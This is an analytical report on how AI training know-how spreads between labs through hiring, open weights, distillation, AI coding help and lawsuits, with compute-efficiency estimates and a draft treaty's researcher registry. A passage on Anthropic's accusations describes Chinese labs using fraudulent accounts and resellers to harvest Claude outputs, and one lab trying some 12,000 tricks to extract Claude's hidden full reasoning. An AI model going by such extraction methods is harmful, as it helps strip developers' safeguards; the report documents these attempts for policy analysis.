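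A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at the company told Kahn and Goldman that most of the departures were about money. New labs can offer shares that may one day be worth billions, but a large company can pay in cash or in shares that employees can soon sell. Kahn and Goldman also suggest that the new labs may not have enough chips for all the research their staff want to do. Some employees had been frustrated that it was unclear what the company would sell.

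Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and made the weights public. Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, reports that it has 975 billion parameters, uses about 41 billion at a time and trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The usual rule of thumb gives its training compute:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is more than three times what Reflection used for Beam. Yet Beam, released three months later, scored about five points higher on the October scale. A shortage of compute for the main run therefore can't explain why Inkling was behind Beam, though the company may have had too little left for experiments.

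Thinking Machines' Inkling ranked thirteenth of roughly 100 models when it came out, and the company described it as "not the strongest model available today, closed or open". Thinking Machines was aiming at customers who want to adapt a model to their own work, so it may have cared less about the ranking than its rivals did. It supplemented the knowledge of its staff, many of them former OpenAI researchers, with the output of other developers' models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the last phase of training used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

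It is still impressive that its staff built a very large model from scratch in 17 months, despite losing several founders. Few new companies have built one that large. The staff knew how to train such a model, but that experience was not enough to catch up with the leaders.

### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta tried the same thing with far more chips. It already knew how to train large models, and its largest Llama 3 model was almost level with GPT-4o in July 2024, but the Llama 4 models of April 2025 disappointed many developers. That summer Meta set up a new AI group under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and began hiring from its rivals.

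Meta reportedly offered pay of hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases billions. Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became chief scientist of Meta's new group. Meta also hired co-founders of two of the new labs, Tulloch from Thinking Machines and Daniel Gross from Safe Superintelligence. Zeki's figures suggest that the hiring campaign continued well into 2026, when Meta was the second most common destination for people leaving DeepMind.

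The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after the hiring began. It was two months behind Anthropic on Epoch AI's index. By 2 September, a later version, Muse Spark 1.3, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). Only some of Meta's partners had access to that version, so outsiders could not yet test it widely.

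In October Meta released two more models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Chen reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lambert also judged Meta's new models similar to the best from OpenAI and Google on traditional benchmarks, just over a year after Meta changed direction. But Meta sells Muse Wonder Full only with its coding tool. The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

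Meta provides the best evidence that a company can acquire know-how quickly by hiring. It went from disappointing models to nearly the best in about 15 months, and the improvement came soon after it replaced much of its leadership. It already had chips, money and experienced engineers, so the new staff could start work immediately. A company without these would probably take longer, as Thinking Machines did.

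Other things changed besides Meta's hiring, however. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the new models the next step on the company's "scaling ladder", which suggests that they also took more compute than earlier ones. DeepSeek and others had also published their methods for reasoning training, so Meta's existing engineers could have learned much of what they needed without new colleagues. Nobody can tell how well Meta would have done if it had spent the money it used for hiring on chips instead.

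### DeepSeek's staff

DeepSeek came close to the frontier with very few people from American labs. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to look up the careers of the 223 people credited on the company's first five major papers. They found past employers or universities for 201 of them. More than half of those, 111, had only ever been at Chinese institutions.

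Another 49 had been at an American institution at some point, and 31 of those had stayed only a year. They had been at 65 institutions, including universities, hospitals and companies, and no institution accounted for more than three of them. So there is no sign that a team moved from OpenAI or Google to DeepSeek the way OpenAI staff moved to Thinking Machines.

OpenAlex probably exaggerates the foreign ties, because it can confuse researchers who share a name. For example, it places some DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital or at a drug company in 2025, which is unlikely for language-model engineers. It could also miss people who worked at an American lab but published nothing there. Not everyone credited on the papers trained models. On the V3 paper, 30 of the 197 authors worked on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance.

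Researchers trained in China can be experienced. Zegart and Johnston compared DeepSeek's authors with the people listed on the system card for OpenAI's o1, using the h-index, which is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The median was 7 for DeepSeek and 6 for OpenAI. The core group of 31 people who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 10. DeepSeek's skilled researchers had stayed together for more than a year, so they could build up tacit knowledge through their own experiments.

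Two later papers, including the one on V4, raised the number of contributors to 356. Of the 271 whose affiliations are known, 145 had only been at Chinese institutions, still more than half. The core group is more international, as only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole recorded careers in China. Foreign study may have mattered more to DeepSeek than the overall figures suggest, though a year at an American university does not teach anyone how OpenAI trains its models.

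*DeepSeek-V4* puts DeepSeek's model three to six months behind the best. If that is about right, hiring from a leading lab can't be essential for getting within half a year of the frontier, though it might be for reaching it. A registry of everyone who had worked at an American lab would have missed almost all of DeepSeek's staff. It would also miss the people they have trained and the researchers who have since taken DeepSeek's methods to Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance.

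### Trade-secret suits

American labs can sue when a departing employee takes files or code, but the law gives them little control over what people remember. The best-known case began in September 2025, when xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets by hiring xAI employees. xAI said that former staff had taken confidential material, including source code for its chatbot Grok.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI refile. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". xAI had cited eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time. Employees who move together may well bring know-how with them, but that alone does not make the new employer liable.

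The second version of the suit focused on one engineer and a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it on 15 June 2026, this time permanently. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced him to take secrets, or that he revealed any in the presentation. Lin also held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Labs can therefore still ask about experience in interviews, where a candidate can easily reveal that an idea failed without handing over any files.

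In August xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse the decision, arguing that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" for such claims (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026). Its separate suit against the engineer was still pending in June (Konduparty, 2026). The engineer denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI says he never worked there.

Even if xAI wins its appeal, it would have to prove that OpenAI used the secrets, which the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls one of the hardest problems in such cases. Stolen code might turn up in a rival's files, but a decision to skip an experiment leaves almost no trace, and a finished model rarely contains evidence of where its developer learned a training method.

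## Know-how carried by AI models rather than people

A developer can benefit from another lab's training know-how without hiring the lab's staff. It can download the lab's model and train it further, train its own model on that model's answers, or have an AI system write and debug its training code.

### Starting from someone else's model

Open weights let a newcomer skip pre-training. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, did this with its programming model, Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base. To choose a base, Cursor tested how well models predicted its own code, how much they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state.

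Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as in K2-Horizon's main stage, training took roughly 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion). Cursor needed neither that compute nor people who could keep such a run going.

Cursor still did a lot of training, first continuing Kimi's pre-training on mostly code, then using reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Open weights also gave it something to experiment on. It gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of extra training on code and put each version through the same reinforcement learning. Versions that predicted code better beforehand earned higher rewards afterwards, which suggested that the extra training was worthwhile.

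During reinforcement learning, the model tried each task several times in a copy of the tool that customers use. Cursor started from GRPO but, as in Dr. GRPO, did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four attempts are all correct but one loses 0.02 for clumsy style, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. Dividing by the standard deviation would give the clumsy attempt an advantage of about −1.73, the same size as that of a single right answer among four. Cursor could take this refinement from a published paper, as it took the base model from Moonshot.

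Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software in several programming languages. Cursor calls these scores comparable to the best systems of the time. During reinforcement learning, both the average score and the best score across several attempts rose, so training seems to have both added new solutions and made the model more reliable.

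Building on Kimi's open weights did not give Cursor practice in pre-training a very large model. It turned to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, for help with its next one. Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reports that the two companies were training a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters from scratch, on over 100,000 chips, with no further use of Kimi. SpaceX then bought Cursor, and Cursor (2026) said that the deal gave it access to the world's largest fleet of graphics chips. Cursor gained the chips and a partner with pre-training experience at the same time, but open weights had let it sell a strong product before it had either.

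Many other companies depend on open models. According to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), nearly 200 American start-ups urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer collects questions and has a stronger model, the teacher, answer them. It discards answers that fail a check, such as a wrong sum or a program that doesn't run. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights.

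Strictly, as Epoch AI points out, distillation means training a student model on all the probabilities that a teacher model gives to possible next tokens. Suppose the teacher gives 60% to one token, 30% to another and 10% to a third. Training on those figures teaches the student that the second token was also reasonable, which finished text containing only the first token would not show. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text, so most disputes about distillation concern the weaker version, in which the student is trained on text alone.

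DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller Qwen models. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, the examples came to about 4 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations (6 × 32 billion parameters × 4 billion tokens). That is less than a four-thousandth of V3's pre-training compute, not counting the compute used to pre-train the student.

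The data can be cheap to buy. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable cost $50 per million output tokens in July 2026. At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000.

The table gives the results on AIME, on MATH and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher, 37 billion active parameters) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
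| 32-billion-parameter Qwen student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion-parameter Qwen student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter Qwen student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model, trained to imitate a good reasoning model, scored far higher on AIME than the 47% DeepSeek had achieved using reinforcement learning alone on a model of the same size.

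A single test can be misleading, as the smallest student model's results show. It kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but little more than a third on AIME. Its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

### How much compute distillation saves

The saving matters most to labs with far less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI judges that distillation probably gives such labs a several-fold gain in compute efficiency, but less than tenfold. A lab with a tenth of a leader's compute and a fourfold gain would perform as if it had 40% of the leader's compute.

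The evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. The scores of models distilled from R1 suggest that it cuts pre-training compute by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. For a broader measure, Epoch AI looks at Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. GPT-5-mini is another clue. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to it only about 56% of the time, though the smaller model does much worse on some tests, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge.

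Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and said the labs had used resellers to get around this. In September, it extended the accusation to seven Chinese companies (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

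| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
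| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; bought transcripts from vendors |

Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax at least 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the R1 examples contain. On the same assumption, the 150,000 exchanges in the February accusation against DeepSeek come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than half the R1 set. These counts only loosely indicate how much a lab learned, because some exchanges served other purposes. For example, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies to them as Kimi's.

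The most valuable material is the model's reasoning, which Anthropic now shows only in summary. Anthropic says one lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the full reasoning, and then scaled up the few that worked. Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which the public can't use. Holding a model back therefore seems to protect it from distillation, but the developer gives up most of the model's sales.

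Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data. It has published summaries rather than the records, so outsiders can't check most of the claims, and it competes with the companies it accuses. In September the FBI and two other US agencies made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

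In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said there was no evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Thinking Machines did use Kimi K2.5 to generate some of Inkling's training data, although Moonshot offers that model openly. In September the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

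A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had become public only two weeks before Kimi K3 came out. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless". Two weeks is far too short to pre-train a model like K3, but it may be enough for post-training, which took under two weeks for the largest K2-Horizon model. The timing also doesn't rule out distillation from older Claude models. Anthropic's September report says that most of the customer requests Moonshot relayed went to Claude Opus.

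### Ability without the method

A student model can learn to solve problems from a teacher model's answers, but its developers learn little about how to train a model like the teacher. They can't tell from the answers which tasks the leading lab trained on, how it scored attempts, how it kept the run stable or which experiments failed. When the leader improves its model, a follower that relies on distillation has to collect new answers. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

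A lab that distils another lab's model can improve on what it copied if it also does large-scale reinforcement learning of its own. Epoch AI, citing Lambert, thinks that reasoning well across many kinds of task usually requires such training. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in a memo that developers who build on distillation should have little confidence in their models' reliability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said that because Chinese labs distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", which would follow only if those labs did nothing but distil.

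American agencies say distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. But Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. This suggests that distillation is not enough by itself, since the companies would have little reason to experiment so much if they could simply copy the results.

A lab that gains abilities from another lab's model can also learn training methods in the process. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria and used the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. Engineers who train a model this way get practice in running reinforcement learning, even though another lab's model does the grading.

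Still, if the accusations are broadly right, some labs that are a few months behind on benchmarks are further behind in knowing how to achieve those results themselves.

### AI systems that write training code

A model can also help with the engineering. Anthropic's September report alleges that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and reinforcement-learning tasks, and to research network designs. The report also alleges that Z.ai used Claude to filter training data and to write tasks with solutions and tests, and that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software, then launch and monitor training runs.

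These examples show that working labs find the help useful, but not that a beginner could train a large model with it, because all three companies already had experienced engineers. Anthropic doesn't say how large SenseTime's runs were or how much time Claude saved.

Cursor's own benchmark gives some idea of the debugging a coding model can do. The tasks come from its engineers' daily work and typically require changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. In one task, a program reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The model has to search logs full of irrelevant warnings to discover that another tool mistranslated a line of code, which let an old error persist through each new attempt. Finding the random-seed bug in Hugging Face's training run took similar investigation. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on the benchmark, but most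 of the tasks are ordinary software engineering, so the score doesn't measure skill at training models.

*No Second Run* provides more direct evidence, reporting that its team's AI agents helped trace faults in a 30-billion-parameter model. Kimi K3 has more than 90 times as many parameters. Runs of that size can bring new faults, and each failed attempt costs far more. It is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, that agents that help with small and medium-sized runs will be as useful in frontier training.

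Leading labs may gain the most from this help, since they have the best models and enough chips to run many copies. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that AI's effect on the speed of the labs' research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected this to change within a few years. Claude Fable 5 has come out since, so the effect may already be larger.

Followers can also train a leader's engineering skill into their own models. The abilities that Alibaba allegedly took from Claude include writing kernels, the small programs that carry out a network's calculations on a chip. Alibaba keeps its best models closed but releases most of the others. If the skill carries over to one of its open Qwen models, anyone who downloads that model gets some of the skill too.

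Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts in the DeepSeek campaign to specific researchers. It could do so only because Claude runs on computers where Anthropic can see the requests. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines send no requests to its developer, and the skill they get from the model doesn't appear in employment records.

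## How much know-how achieves without computing power

Know-how cuts the compute a developer needs, but probably not enough for a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute to overtake them. It is much more useful to a developer who only wants to match a model from a year or two ago.

### Separating know-how from compute

Three researchers at MIT tried to work out statistically how much of a model's performance comes from know-how. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had a figure for training compute and a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, adjusted so that pure guessing scores zero. They then fitted this equation:

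ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

- y is the model's score, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which allows for the fact that a point is harder to gain near the top of the scale than in the middle.
- β₀ is a constant.
- c is training compute, from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, and β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute.
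- δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in. It stands for shared progress, the improvements in method that reached developers in general.
- ν depends on the developer. It stands for the "secret sauce", whatever a company does better than others across all its models.
- ε is whatever remains, and belongs to the individual model.

The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by e^0.789, or about 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1. With ten times the compute, its odds would be 2.2 to 1, which is a score of 69%.

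The other terms convert into compute in the same way. For models released between July 2024 and March 2025, δ is 0.692 higher than for those released before October 2023. Multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, would have the same effect.

For example, a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and keeps 2,048 chips busy for about 54 days. With the typical methods of early 2023, a developer would have needed 7.5 times as much compute for the same result, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The same cluster would have needed 405 days to do this, and finishing in 54 days would have required 15,360 chips.

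### Who has the secret sauce

The differences between developers are larger than the shared progress. This table converts ν into compute for the ten main developers. A factor of 10 means the developer gets as much from one unit of compute as a typical small developer gets from ten.

| Developer | Compute factor | Statistically distinguishable from small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | Yes |
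| Microsoft | 60 | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 9 | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | Yes |
| Meta | 5 | Borderline |
| DeepSeek | 2 | No |

Microsoft probably didn't know six times as much about training as OpenAI in 2024. Its best-known models then, the Phi series, were small and relied heavily on synthetic data, and Epoch AI cites them as a good example of how such data can reduce training compute. The equation doesn't count the compute behind the models that generated the data, so some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency came from other models.

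The estimates for the leading labs are also very imprecise. The 95% range for OpenAI's factor is roughly 0.2 to 550. The study is therefore good evidence that some companies train small models more efficiently than others, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI or Anthropic know that their rivals don't.

Models from the same developer also differ widely in efficiency. After allowing for developer and period, Mertens and colleagues find that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. Some of this gap reflects specialisation and experiments that went badly. Errors in the compute figures also add to the measured gap, so the true one is probably smaller. Still, if even half of it is real, a company with the know-how doesn't reliably produce an efficient model.

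### The best models and the small ones

Compute matters most at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues credit compute with 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. They summarise compute's share as 80% to 90%.

Between those two models, the top score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, while training compute rose about 5,000-fold. Extra compute alone would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. GPT-4.5 was less efficient than expected for its developer and date, which subtracted 1.3.

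Know-how counts for much more at lower levels of ability. Google's Flan-UL2 scored about 17% after 10^23.1 operations. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18% after 10^21.4, which is 50 times less. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, they found that the compute needed to score 15% fell about 8,000-fold. Someone who wants to match an older model can therefore replace a great deal of compute with know-how, at least on this test.

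### Weak points in the estimates

The finding about the frontier depends on outsiders' guesses about compute. OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's size or data, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If GPT-4.5 took a tenth of the estimated compute, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the 2.5 gain.

A check that doesn't use those estimates appears to contain a mistake, and the result looks less favourable to compute once this is corrected. The check treats DeepSeek-V3 as the best model of the last period and puts its training compute at 10^25.8 operations. That figure matches a calculation using all 671 billion of V3's parameters, but only 37 billion are used for any one token. The correct figure is about 10^24.5, which is 18 times lower.

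From Llama 2 70B to V3, the score rose from 30.2% to 73.2%, a gain of 1.84 in log-odds. With the corrected figure, compute accounts for 0.789 × (24.5 − 23.9), or about 0.5, which is only about a quarter of the gain. Better methods and data would have to account for the rest. The published breakdown can't be used here, because its parts add up to 1.2 but its stated total is 2.5. The calculation is rough, since correcting other mixture-of-experts models in the data could also change β. But it suggests that "80% to 90%" describes developers who spent heavily on compute better than an efficient follower.

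The figure for shared progress is also unstable. It is 7.5 for all 809 models but 2.2 for the 122 from the main developers. Among those 122, it is 1.7 for the half trained with less compute and 51 for the half trained with more. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the figure for all developers is 11, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models is 186-fold rather than 41-fold.

The biggest omission is reasoning training. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute such models use while answering. With those models included, frontier progress depended less on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth ten times the pre-training compute, though the models cost more to run. If that estimate is right,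 one method that several labs reproduced within months was worth more than all the shared progress in the MIT data. Those data stop in March 2025, just as reasoning models were becoming common.

### Methods that need scale

Some know-how is more useful to a developer with more chips. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. They estimated by extrapolation that the advantage would be about 350-fold at the size of a typical notable model in 2023. Most later changes to the transformer reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size they tested, and all of these changes together reduced it less than tenfold.

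The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI accepts that the effect is probably real but thinks better data also explains much of the progress.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow the discovery of new methods, because a method that helps only large models looks unremarkable in small tests. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concludes that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. Both conclusions could hold if most new methods take little compute to develop but the few that matter most show their value only at scale.

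### Why copying doesn't close a tenfold gap

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that a follower with a tenth of a leader's compute would still lag even if it learned all the leader's methods on the day the leader released a model. The follower would have to train its own model, which might take three months, and the leader would improve in the meantime. In practice, the follower also needs time to find out which methods work on its own chips and data.

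Leaders learn from followers too, especially when followers publish their methods. If a follower invents a way to halve training compute and the leader adopts it, both can do twice as much, and a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold. To catch up, the follower needs something that helps it more than it helps the leader. Distillation does, but Epoch AI thinks it narrows the gap only several-fold.

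The best reason to think copying could be enough is that leading labs use most of their compute to find out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. In principle, a rival that already knew exactly what to do could skip all of that and spend only about a tenth as much.

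But MiniMax and Z.ai still experiment heavily. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent over a year and 12.3% of the $216 million Z.ai spent. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with more copying, but without its video models the share could be as low as 12.2%. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and the figures measure dollars rather than computing operations.

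Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it doesn't rule out another breakthrough like reasoning training. Thinking Machines, which has experienced staff but comparatively few chips, is consistent with that conclusion.

### R1 and o1

DeepSeek-R1 is the strongest evidence that know-how can make up for less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek published results for both models on 11 benchmarks, and by Epoch AI's count when R1 came out, o1 scored higher on six of them. On those figures, R1 roughly matched o1 with about a tenth of the training compute.

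The estimate for R1 is fairly solid. Nearly all of it comes from pre-training V3, for which DeepSeek disclosed the parameter and token counts. Epoch AI added about 6 × 10²³ operations for reasoning training, an estimate based on earlier DeepSeek papers. It assumed 8,000 steps, 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question, or about 520 million answers. The figures DeepSeek later gave for R1-Zero come to only 5.3 million answers. Reasoning training therefore probably added very little, which would put R1's total closer to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

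The estimate for o1 is much weaker. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little extra compute for reasoning training, and OpenAI has confirmed neither. DeepSeek also chose which benchmarks to report, so o1 may have been better overall.

Timing also explains part of the difference. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and V3 seven months later. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, it would fall by a factor of 10^(7/12), or about 3.8, in seven months. Ordinary progress could therefore account for a good part of the tenfold difference, and for nearly all of it at the top of Epoch AI's range.

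When R1 came out, Epoch AI judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency, and OpenAI had already announced o3. DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's previous model very cheaply, which doesn't show that it knew more than OpenAI. The result is compatible with the argument that a lab with as little compute as DeepSeek can't take the lead.

Reports from 2026 describe the same pattern on a larger scale. Li (2026), in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, writes that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train. American AI specialists who visited 14 Chinese labs estimated that China has an eighth of America's usable compute but that its models are only six to eight months behind, according to Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026). They calculated that the labs get four to seven times as much ability from each unit of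 compute as scaling laws would predict. Their calculation is a rough comparison of whole countries, and more than half of China's compute goes into serving users.

Besides know-how, extra compute and distillation are possible explanations. American officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the V4 report, unlike the one on V3, doesn't name the chips. If DeepSeek had more compute than outsiders think, it was less efficient than it appears. Distillation could also account for some of the ability, although analysts quoted in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) don't think it accounts for all of it.

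### What a hidden project would need

A secret project may worry a government even if it only reaches a level that the leading labs passed a year or two earlier. The more know-how the project has, the fewer chips it needs to hide to reach that level.

If the compute needed to match V3 falls tenfold in a year, a team that knows the newer methods could match it in 54 days with about 205 chips, while a team that knows only the old ones would still need the 2,048 that DeepSeek used. Across Epoch AI's range for that fall, the better-informed team would need between about 40 and about 1,000 chips. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, estimates a faster fall of about 20-fold over a year, but with a range of twofold to 200-fold. Such estimates are often based on a line fitted through only a handful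 of models, so the true rate is very uncertain.

These savings count only successful final runs. An inexperienced team may need several attempts, and each failed full-size run uses as much compute as a successful one. If a team would have needed five runs to get one success, and an experienced engineer prevents the four failures, the project needs a fifth of the compute, whatever method it uses.

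A limit on the size of training runs would therefore weaken every year unless governments kept lowering it. Slowing the spread of know-how would give them more time, but a registry could help with only part of this. In the comparison between Flan-UL2 and Minitron, shared progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to the reduction in compute. Many developers already have access to shared progress, often through papers and code, so watching the people who first made it would do little to keep it from a hidden project.

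## How quickly a registry of researchers would go out of date

The closest thing to a detailed plan for a personnel registry is in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt to frontier development led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. It would also ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, since better methods would weaken the limit.

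### What Article IX would record

Article IX of the draft covers checks that nobody is doing the banned research. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. American and Chinese investigators could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas. An international body could monitor those people's employment status, and the two countries could place auditors in organisations where banned work would be easy to hide, such as former AI labs.

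The draft covers employment monitoring, the part that needs a registry, in a single clause and sets no rule for who must report a change of job or how soon. *Article IX*, a version on the website of the 2025 book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also covers the researchers' whereabouts.

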